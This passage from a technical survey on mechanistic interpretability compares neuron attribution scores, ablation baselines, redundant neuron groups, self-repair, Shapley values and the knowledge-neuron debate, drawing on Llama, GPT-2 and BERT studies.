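The comparison is also unfair to log-probability increase and to integrated gradients in the form that Dai and colleagues introduced. Both estimate the effect of a neuron's whole activation, whereas the measured slope is the change in probability per unit of activation. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and a slope of 0.02, and another has an activation of 0.1 and a slope of 0.2. Removing the first lowers the probability by about 0.1 and removing the second lowers it by about 0.02, even though the second has the steeper slope. In gated models, the slope also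 depends on the arbitrary scale of the activation. The slope is the right quantity for predicting the result of a small adjustment, but it doesn't measure how much the neuron contributes on a given prompt.

The correlations are not very stable. In nearly the same comparison, the first report found correlations of 0.98 for NeurGrad on Llama2-7B and 0.78 on Llama2-70B, while the later figures are 0.81 and 1.00. For integrated gradients on Llama2-7B, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Zhao and colleagues point out that single neurons have very small effects in Llama2, so noise can affect the measured slopes. The differences between methods on Llama2-7B are not much larger than these changes, so they are weak evidence for any particular ranking of the methods.

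In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues shifted up to 4,096 random neurons at once, each by up to 0.5 in the direction that NeurGrad predicted would raise the probability of the answer. The correlation between the size of the shift and the change in probability fell as they shifted more neurons, but stayed at 0.7 or above in both BERT-base and Llama2-7B. With shifts of up to 2, it was still above 0.5 in Llama2-7B.

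The correlation of 0.7, which they call strong, is not high for this kind of test. Even a quantity that grows with the square of the shift would have a correlation of 0.97 with the shift over a range starting from zero. With an average of 0.7, the probability must often have risen unevenly or even fallen. The slopes of single neurons therefore seem to predict the direction of a combined effect fairly well, but they predict its size poorly.

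### Groups of neurons selected by each score

The largest comparison is in an appendix to Shilov and colleagues' study of neuron groups. They ran a million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and used each of eight scores to select the top five neurons in each of 30 layers. For each score, they formed groups from neurons that often ranked near the top together, then counted how many of 852,263 prompts those groups could explain. To explain a prompt, a group had to change the output strongly when they removed it (a KL of at least 0.7 nats) and largely preserve the output when they kept it and removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers (a KL of at most 0.2 nats).

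| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient of the top prediction's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient of the actual next token's log-probability | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction's log-probability alone | 6.31% |
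| Write length | 2.74% |
| Activation size | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Activation size explained less than a third as many prompts as activation times gradient. Multiplying activation size by the length of the neuron's output vector corrects for the activation's arbitrary scale, but made almost no difference. Standardising activation size didn't help either, so its poor performance can't simply be due to some neurons being highly active on every text.

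As in Yu and Ananiadou's test, activation size was useful as a multiplier. Multiplying the gradient by the activation raised the share of prompts explained from 6.31% to 9.94%.

Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by taking the successful groups from activation times gradient and exchanging neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups therefore still consist of neurons that a good score had selected, in layers where groups of that size had worked. Groups picked entirely at random would probably explain far fewer prompts, so the bottom row does not show that activation size is no better than chance.

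Shilov and colleagues removed neurons by setting them to zero, which favours activation times gradient because that score is the first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation. Setting them to their mean activation instead might have narrowed the gap between ordinary and standardised activations, or even reversed their order. It seems much less likely to help the scores that don't use a gradient, which explained fewer than half as many prompts as the gradient alone.

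Another reason for caution is that neurons form a group only if they rank highly together on many prompts. A score could identify the right neurons on each prompt and still yield few explained prompts if those neurons differed from one prompt to the next.

A smaller experiment by Shilov and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Earlier research had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that carry out addition. It did this by learning which directions in the model's activations carry the answer, then finding the neurons whose output vectors line up with those directions. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's 14,336 neurons by activation times gradient, averaged over 256 prompts for each kind of question. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for ordinary addition, and 14 of the 15 that the earlier research had linked to questions about days of the week. Forty neurons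 chosen at random would be expected to include fewer than one. This is good evidence, independent of zero ablation, that the score finds neurons that matter. But Shilov and colleagues didn't test activation size on the same task.

None of the three studies compares log-probability increase with activation times gradient. Shilov and colleagues left out log-probability increase, Yu and Ananiadou left out gradients, and Zhao and colleagues tested the gradient without multiplying it by the activation. A simple direct comparison would be to choose ten neurons by each score on the same prompts, remove them with both a zero and a mean baseline, and record the KL and the target's log-probability. Until someone does this, activation times gradient looks like the better choice for a first shortlist, because it is much faster to compute and includes neurons at earlier positions and effects that pass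 through later layers.

### Attribution benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is a standard way to compare attribution methods. It ranks a model's components by the scores a method gives them, keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces the activations of the others with their values from a counterfactual prompt. It measures what fraction of the model's preference for the right answer, measured as a logit difference, remains. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 0 when every component is replaced and 3 for the reduced model, the result is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for sets containing between 0.1% and 100% of the components, and the final score is the area under the resulting curve.

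Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, added single neurons to the benchmark, using four subject-verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. They also introduced a method that learns the ranking directly. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps approximately the k highest-ranked neurons, replaces the others, and adjusts the scores so that the reduced model gives the right answer more reliably. The main results for neurons, with averages calculated from the eight tasks, were:

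| Method | Average score | Range over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ranking (Matryoshka) | 6.2 | 4.4 to 8.2 |
| Older method that learns which neurons to keep | 4.8 | 1.9 to 7.4 |
| Change in activation times gradient | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.26 |

The learned ranking seems four times as good as the gradient estimates partly because of how the benchmark calculates the score. A score of 6.2 means that, on average, the reduced models preferred the right answer about six times as strongly as the full model did. They can do so by leaving out neurons that oppose the answer. Such large gains are plausible given Yu and Ananiadou's finding that positive and negative scores nearly cancel in Llama-7B. A ranking with such a high score is good at separating neurons that support the answer from those that oppose it, but the reduced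 model no longer behaves like the original.

Arora and colleagues point out this problem and also note that the area under the curve depends mostly on large sets. Half of it comes from sets with more than 50% of the neurons, and less than 1% of the range covers sets with up to 1% of them. The score is therefore of very little use for finding a few dozen important neurons. The dependence on large sets also explains why a random order scores 0.25, since its result rises from about 0 to 1 as the set grows from half of the neurons to all of them.

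They therefore propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the reduced model gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternative, with much more weight on small sets. By this measure, the learned ranking was either better than integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on the type of component. Choosing small values of k more often during training put it ahead. The learned ranking's large advantage in the table therefore doesn't carry over to finding small sets.

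On the benchmark, a single gradient did as well as integrated gradients at ranking neurons. When Arora and colleagues ranked attention heads and whole MLP layers, the single gradient scored 0.14 on each arithmetic task, slightly below a random order, while integrated gradients scored between 0.9 and 1.2. Replacing a whole layer changes the residual stream far more than replacing one neuron, so a straight-line estimate is much more likely to fail. Poor results for single gradients on heads and layers are therefore not a good reason to avoid using them for neurons.

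Arora and colleagues also ranked heads and layers by exact reruns, replacing one component at a time and measuring the change. On the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, this ranking averaged a compactness of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients with ten steps and 0.48 for the learned ranking. More than half of the gap between exact reruns and integrated gradients comes from one task, on which the reruns did very badly. Even so, measuring each component's effect exactly did not produce the best sets. A rerun measures a component's effect while all the others are working normally, and that effect can be quite different once many of the others have been replaced.

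## Redundant neurons and the need to test groups

When two neurons can perform the same function, removing either one may barely change the model's output distribution, even though removing both would change it substantially. Single-neuron scores are therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing several neurons at once.

### Why single scores need not add up

Suppose neurons A and B both feed into a later part of the model that can add 2 to the logit of "Paris". The result depends on whether that part needs one of them or both:

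| Neurons left in place | Added to "Paris" if either is enough | Added to "Paris" if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 2 | 0 |
| B only | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two neurons, A and B, can raise a logit by 2. If either neuron is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though removing both lowers the logit by 2. If both are needed, removing either one lowers the logit by 2, so each scores 2. The scores then sum to 4, although removing both neurons lowers the logit by only 2.

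Researchers call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that methods based on removal cannot fully recover an OR gate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built one into a tiny transformer and tried three search methods on it. Two found only one of the gate's two inputs, and the third found neither. The paper's own algorithm deletes the first input it tests, because removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep the other.

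Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also starting from a run on an altered prompt, where both neurons have the wrong values, and restoring one neuron at a time. This works when the two neurons act as an OR gate, because restoring either one brings the answer back. Removal is the better test for an AND gate, where restoring only one neuron does nothing.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of removing any set of components is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on. For two neurons, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects. It is +2 for the OR gate and −2 for the AND gate. A set of six neurons has 57 interaction terms.

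The interactions can be large enough that removing more components does less harm. Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses on sentences such as "John gave a book to", where it has to predict the other person's name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of those 26 heads lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 4.75, while replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact, but replacing them when the circuit had already been replaced raised it by 1.08.

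Neurons can also look redundant when their logit contributions just add up. Suppose "Paris" leads its only rival by 6 logits, and neurons A and B each contribute 4 to that lead. The probability of "Paris" is 0.998 with both neurons, 0.88 with one and 0.12 with neither. Removing one neuron lowers the log-probability by 0.12 nats, but removing both lowers it by 2.12, more than eight times the sum of the single effects. Removing either neuron lowers the logit difference by 4, and removing both lowers it by 8. The logit difference is therefore worth checking before concluding that one neuron takes over from another.

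### Finding neurons that work together

Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons, so nobody can test them all. Shilov and colleagues looked instead for neurons that tend to be important on the same prompts:

1. On each of about ten million prompts, they scored neurons at the last position by the size of activation times gradient, and kept the top five in each of the first 30 layers.
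2. They connected two neurons if both made the top five on the same prompts far more often than chance would predict, given how often each did so separately. A connection needed at least five shared prompts and a count at least eight standard deviations above the expected one.
3. They divided this network into groups, which they call communities, with the Leiden algorithm. It looks for sets of nodes with many strong connections among themselves. They ran it at six settings, some of which favour larger groups, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
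4. They took 17 "always on" neurons out of the groups because these ranked in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group may have neurons in many layers, so each test applies to some set S of those layers. In all the tests, they set activations to zero at the last position and measured the KL divergence D(P‖Q), where P is the original output distribution and Q is the resulting one.

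| Test | MLP neurons removed in the layers S | KL required (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

At a KL of 0.7, tokens drawn from the original model are about half as likely under the altered one, by geometric mean. At 0.2, they are about 82% as likely. The layer test is needed because any group would seem sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prediction. Even a group that passes isn't sufficient by itself, since the attention heads and all the MLP neurons in other layers are left intact.

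For 10.3% of the test prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% for explanations spanning at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. When groups were limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts still had an explanation in at least one layer. The method has many chances to succeed by luck because it tries many groups and sets of layers on each prompt. In a smaller experiment, groups with shuffled members explained about 3% of prompts, so perhaps two thirds of the coverage depends on having found the right combinations of neurons.

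The groups do fairly specific things. Some complete common phrases such as "each other", one determines whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and another lowers the probability of the word "fraction". Grammar groups make up only 2.9% of those that Shilov and colleagues classified, but they cover 15.3% of the prompts explained by the classified groups. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

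They also describe several limits of the search. It covers only the last position, so it misses groups that pass information from one token to another. At each setting, the algorithm puts a neuron in only one group, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The results also depend on the prompts and settings, and the search may miss a group because the gradient scores missed its members. The 10.3% is therefore not an upper limit on how often small groups of neurons matter.

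### Six neurons after "an"

The group that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an" passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". To measure how often the group matters after "an", Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group had passed the tests on them. They tested the group's six neurons, which are in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. Those six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total.

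| MLP neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL (nats) | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing the six group members alone did more damage than removing them along with almost everything else in their layers. Some of the other neurons probably make the vowel-initial words less likely, much as the heads outside GPT-2's circuit make the right name less likely once the circuit is removed.

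The researchers then took 100 prompts on which the group had passed and tried all 64 subsets of the group, keeping the other MLP neurons in the six layers at zero, except the always-on ones. They name neurons by layer and number, so L14:11888 is neuron 11,888 in layer 14.

| Group members kept | Mean KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
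| All except those two and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 only | 0.07 |
| L14:11888 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron L14:11888 restores most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Ranking the neurons by removing one at a time would put all six near zero here. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting".

The group could produce this pattern simply by adding logits, without any neuron responding to another's absence. Suppose that without the group, vowel-initial words are 4.5 logits behind all other words, and that L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 add 4.6, 4.2 and 2.2 logits, while the other three neurons add 2.5 in total. With all six, vowel-initial words lead by 9 logits. Without L14:11888 they still lead by 4.4, which gives them a probability of about 99%. Removing L5:3846 as well cuts the lead to 0.2 and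 the probability to about 55%. These values come close to every figure in the table if the other removed neurons account for the remaining 0.06 nats. Other explanations may also fit.

Not every group is this redundant. In the extreme case mentioned earlier, removing one neuron, L23:6134, from a group of seven that copies names from earlier in the text raised the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37. A single-neuron test would find this neuron at once. But these tests also keep the other MLP neurons in the group's layers at zero, so they can't show whether some of those would have made up for the loss in the complete model.

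Redundancy also makes gradient scores too small because the output saturates. When all six neurons are working, vowel-initial words already have almost all the probability. Selecting the top five neurons in each layer may have helped, because a small score can still be among the highest in its layer.

### Self-repair

In the examples so far, the other neurons could be doing the same thing before and after the removal. Self-repair is different: after an ablation, later components change their outputs in a way that offsets some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda measure it as

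self-repair = change in the target's logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect.

In the earlier "Paris" example, the neuron directly contributed 1 to the logit, but the logit fell by only 0.3, so the self-repair is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In their Chinchilla model, replacing the output of attention layer 18 on a factual prompt made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn this from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

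A toy example from the same paper compares two components. Later layers completely erase the first component's output, and they completely compensate for the loss of the second. Ablating either one has zero total effect, but only the second was doing something useful on the clean run.

Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence for self-repair to single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-7B. Later components usually made up for only part of the ablated head's effect, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, so the model predicted better without the head. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out. Rushing and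 Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. They then gradually moved the core neurons' activations from their values on one statement to their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer. The dose λ is 1 at the original value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the complete swap.

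At each dose, they measured how much a later component r contributed to the right answer. This contribution was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1.5, the component contributes −1 on the clean run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 after the complete swap. In an ablation study, the component would appear to start helping when the core neuron fails. By this account, it opposes the core neuron all along, and its help is what remains once the core neuron's opposing effect is gone.

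Of 81 later components, including MLP neurons, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 counteracted the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. The account helps explain why self-repair looks so noisy, because setting a neuron to zero gives a different dose on every pair of prompts.

The evidence comes mainly from one task, with the answer read from one token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so other components may behave differently. They claim a straight-line relationship only for doses between −1 and 1, so a backup that switches on outside that range would not contradict their claim.

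### Looking for backups

Comparing a neuron's direct and total effects on the target's log-probability also helps to distinguish self-repair from redundancy already present on the clean run. If both effects are small, either other writes to the residual stream were already enough to support the prediction, or the neuron never mattered much. If only the total effect is small, later components either compensated for the neuron's removal or were already cancelling its write on the clean run.

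Finding the components that compensate is harder. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any score computed on the intact model. They therefore measure each candidate's effect with a chosen set S in place and again with S removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect increases. They measure the effect as the variance of the logit changes, with tokens weighted by their clean probability. For small changes, this variance is about twice the KL divergence.

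Gong and colleagues tried this on the name task in GPT-2 Small. Removing the model's three main name-copying heads lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensate. The new score ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, however, its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. The method needs two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs, so it could be applied to a shortlist of neurons, but they tested it only on attention heads.

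Few of these backups seem to be dormant before the removal. The eight heads contributed 0.57 logits directly to the right answer before it and 1.68 after. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the heads usually listed as backups have about the same effect whether or not the main heads are present, while another goes from harming the answer to helping it.

Some circuits don't appear to have compact backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections in a circuit that distinguishes living things from objects, then searched the rest of the model for a replacement. It found almost nothing in any of the four models tested. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

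### Shapley values

If neurons overlap, one may still want a single number for each that adds up to the group's total effect. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, provides one. Let V(S) be the model's performance when only the neurons in S are working and the others have a baseline value. Put the neurons in random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in performance when its turn comes. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

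φ_i = average of [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ],

where S is the set of neurons that come before neuron i in each order.

In the OR gate, the neuron that comes first gets 2 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1. In the AND gate, the neuron that comes last gets 2, and each again averages 1. The values add up to the correct total of 2 in both cases, unlike the values from single removals. But they are the same for both gates, so they don't show whether one neuron can replace the other or whether the two depend on each other.

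Ghorbani and Zou (2020) explain in *Neuron Shapley* that this rule is the only way to divide the whole performance among neurons that meets three desirable conditions. A neuron that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable neurons get the same value, and values for two performance measures can be added together. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses these values to rank neurons when a model has room to keep only some of them.

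Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, treating each filter as a neuron. Replacing the ten highest-valued filters with their mean outputs lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing twenty lowered it to 8%. Replacing twenty random filters did not change accuracy.

Calculating the values exactly takes one run for every subset of neurons, and the number of subsets doubles with each added neuron. Removing neurons in random orders gives an estimate. On a smaller image network, Ghorbani and Zou needed about 100,000 samples per filter with plain sampling. Concentrating on the filters whose place in the top 100 was still in doubt reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters. At 10,000 samples for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons, one prompt would take 4.6 billion runs, or about 530 days at 100 runs per second. Ghorbani and Zou also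 cut computation about tenfold by stopping each order once performance had collapsed, but the same saving here would still leave about 53 days per prompt, which is far too slow.

Language-model studies therefore use units larger than neurons. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts. Removing the 70 with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 14%, about as much as removing one high-value expert.

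Shapley values also depend on the baseline. In the OR gate example, if neuron A is equally active on every text, a zero baseline gives each neuron a value of 1. A mean baseline gives both neurons zero, because "removing" A leaves it at its usual value and the gate stays on whatever happens to B. Both results are valid, but the first measures the effect of switching neurons off, while the second measures the effect of setting them to their average activations.

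Removing a group of neurons and measuring the result directly tests whether a behaviour relies on that group and what deleting it would do. Shapley values average over many other combinations, most of which leave the model in a very unusual state. For the six "an" neurons, 64 runs per prompt cover every subset, which is enough to calculate the exact Shapley values and all the interactions. Twenty neurons would need more than a million runs per prompt, so testing the 190 pairs is more practical. If a single number per neuron is still useful, Shapley values can be estimated from random orderings of the neurons.

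## What a high score does and does not show about causes

A high score supports only the claim that a neuron affects the model's output on the prompts tested. Researchers often want to claim more, such as that the neuron recalls capitals or stores a fact, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Six claims about one neuron

Suppose a neuron scores highly for "Paris" on the prompt "The capital of France is". A researcher could make any of the following claims, which run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest:

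| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The neuron's write favours "Paris" | Its contributions to the logits of "Paris" and of competing tokens |
| Removing the neuron changes this output | An ablation and a full rerun on this prompt |
| The neuron matters for questions about capitals | Ablations on prompts that played no part in choosing it, compared with matched random neurons |
| The neuron's function is to recall capitals | Little effect on other tasks, correct predictions about new prompts, and tests of rival descriptions |
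| The model stores the fact about Paris in this neuron | Effects that hold for every way of asking and for questions that depend on the fact, and no second copy elsewhere |
| Editing the neuron will change the fact cleanly | The edit itself, tested on rewordings, consequences and unrelated facts |

A neuron can change the output without itself favouring a token such as "Paris". It can activate later neurons or, as entropy neurons do, change the normalisation scale. Editing a fact can also succeed at a location where the model never stored it.

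A logit contribution supports only the claim about what the neuron writes. It is one term in a sum that exactly equals the clean run's logit, but no intervention has tested whether the output depends on that term.

An ablation is an intervention, so its result measures a causal effect under the conditions tested. For example, setting a neuron to its mean over ordinary text, at the last position, might lower the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.3 nats on average over 200 prompts. With another baseline, metric or set of prompts, the effect might be much larger or disappear.

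The effect of changing a neuron's activation also depends on the size of the change. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post about a 20-hour exploratory project on Google's Gemma-2-2B, describes a layer-18 neuron that affects how far the logit for "Austin" exceeds the logit for "the" as the next token. Raising the neuron's activation by between 0.25 and 2 widened this gap slightly, by 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Ablating the neuron narrowed the gap, but so did shifting its activation a long way in either direction. The ablation alone would have suggested that a stronger activation always favors "Austin".

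Quick scores are still useful for choosing which neurons to ablate. The same project had 239,616 neurons to choose from, and *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes direct readings of their output vectors as approximating "potential influence, not realized effect". It ranked the neurons by the gradient times the difference in activation between two prompts, one leading to "Austin" and the other to "Sacramento". One neuron stood out, and transferring its activation difference to the "Austin" prompt raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and that token's probability from near zero to 15.4%. Changing random neurons instead, or reversing the sign of the change, had much weaker or opposite effects. These interventions provide the causal evidence, while the score only made it practical to find the neuron.

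### Causes that ablation misses

Ablation relies on an idea that the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973: an effect depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes how this idea can mislead people who study neural networks.

One problem is overdetermination, in which either of two causes is enough to produce an effect, as in an OR gate. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it, so stopping one throw would not save the bottle. In Mueller's version for neurons, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. If every test prompt contains both kinds of term, and either neuron can activate the third almost fully, ablating one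 neuron at a time won't reveal either one's effect. Prompts with only geographical terms would reveal the first neuron's effect, so a varied set of prompts helps.

In a related case, called pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first, so there is nothing left for Billy's to break. Backup components in language models are like Billy's rock, since they take effect only when the main component fails. Mueller expects ablation to detect the main component but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, removing either component alone does not change the output, and ablation detects neither.

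Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share. The six neurons that promote vowel-initial words after "an" are close to an example of overdetermination, but if their contributions to the logits simply add up, each neuron's share could be measured with a logit difference. A near-zero effect on probability is therefore weak evidence that a neuron plays no part, while a large effect shows that the output depends on the neuron under the test conditions.

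Mueller recommends ablating a neuron on prompts where it is active, raising its activation on prompts where it is normally inactive, and counting it as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. This can find overdetermining causes but can also produce false positives. Any neuron with a high static score for "Paris" will make that answer more likely if its activation is high enough, even if the model never uses it that way. Activations from real prompts are safer than arbitrarily large ones.

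Another difficulty is that effects don't always carry through a chain of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have been fine. Similarly, an early neuron may activate a value neuron that promotes "Paris" without making "Paris" more likely, because the early neuron may also trigger something that cancels the effect. Query neurons' scores measure only the first link, from the query neuron to the value neuron, so Yu and Ananiadou needed to remove the query neurons and measure the answer's probability.

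The opposite mistake is to ignore every component that has no measurable effect on the output. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in the small model Pythia-70M. The circuit contained a layer 3 unit that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained what activates this unit. Mueller then measured effects on the unit's activation instead of on the output, and found earlier units that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. Measuring effects on the output is right for pruning or predicting performance, but explaining how the model computes something also requires measuring effects on units inside the model.

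### Several explanations for one network

When one set of neurons passes every test, other sets may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible sub-network. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each of its sub-networks alone, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

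They then tried to describe what the neurons in each sub-network do by assigning them logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched their activations. Each sub-network had about 536 consistent descriptions on average, for a total of more than 45,000. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a single explanation either. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every intervention test.

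Larger networks had many more explanations. The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

Many of the 85 sub-networks probably differ only by a neuron or connection that hardly matters, so they may not be 85 distinct theories. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, which leaves few ways to rule out an explanation. Language models receive far more varied inputs, and the result with several gates suggests that this variety should help rule out explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten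 zeros from ones.

Several explanations can be equally good for predicting or controlling the model, but researchers who want to learn which algorithm it uses need stricter tests, such as a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out. In either case, showing that a group of neurons reproduces a behaviour establishes only that the group is sufficient, which does not justify calling it "the circuit".

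A method can also produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to human emotions using standard analyses. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

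Searching for important neurons can lead to the same error. If none of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B affected some behaviour, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 23,000 of them. Retesting the flagged neurons on new prompts removes most of these false positives. Retesting doesn't help with the random network, because ablating a neuron there really does change the output and may do so consistently. The mistake in that case is the description of the neuron's function. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model shows how convincing such a description can be when the model has learned nothing.

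### Do knowledge neurons hold knowledge?

The dispute over knowledge neurons is about whether a neuron's effect on the output shows that it stores a fact. When Dai and colleagues zeroed their knowledge neurons in BERT, about four per fact, the correct answer lost 29% of its probability, compared with 1.5% when they zeroed neurons chosen by activation size. The knowledge neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of them on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

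The small number of neurons per fact is partly a product of the method. Dai and colleagues counted a neuron if it reached a fifth of the highest score on a large enough share of a fact's prompts, and they adjusted that share until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. This procedure would return a handful of neurons even if hundreds contributed. After they removed those neurons, the correct answer still had about 71% of its original probability, so most of the support for it must have come from elsewhere.

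"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also measured activations on sentences collected from the web. The knowledge neurons for a fact had an average activation of 0.49 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.02 on sentences that mentioned only the subject, with a random word hidden. This result fits the idea that the neurons respond to the fact, but it fits equally well with the idea that they help produce a particular word, because the answer was the hidden word only in the first set.

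Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. Using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", they looked for the neurons behind the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those". In BERT, they found one neuron shared by the two singular words and another shared by the two plural words. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities, but such edits seldom changed which word the model preferred. They call the knowledge-neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that the MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which produce certain words in certain contexts.

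Finding grammar neurons undermines the argument that if a method finds a few influential neurons, they must hold a fact. The factual neurons could still hold factual knowledge, since a model could store grammar and facts in the same way.

Niu and colleagues also set two tests for methods that edit facts. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. If a model learns that a dentist treats toothaches, it should also agree that a dentist treats tooth pain. Existing methods did poorly on both tests. However, a model might store the two directions of a fact separately, so editing one would not change the other. Whether such one-way associations count as knowledge depends partly on how the word is defined, but the failures are direct evidence against any claim that the edits carry over to reversed and reworded versions of a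 fact.

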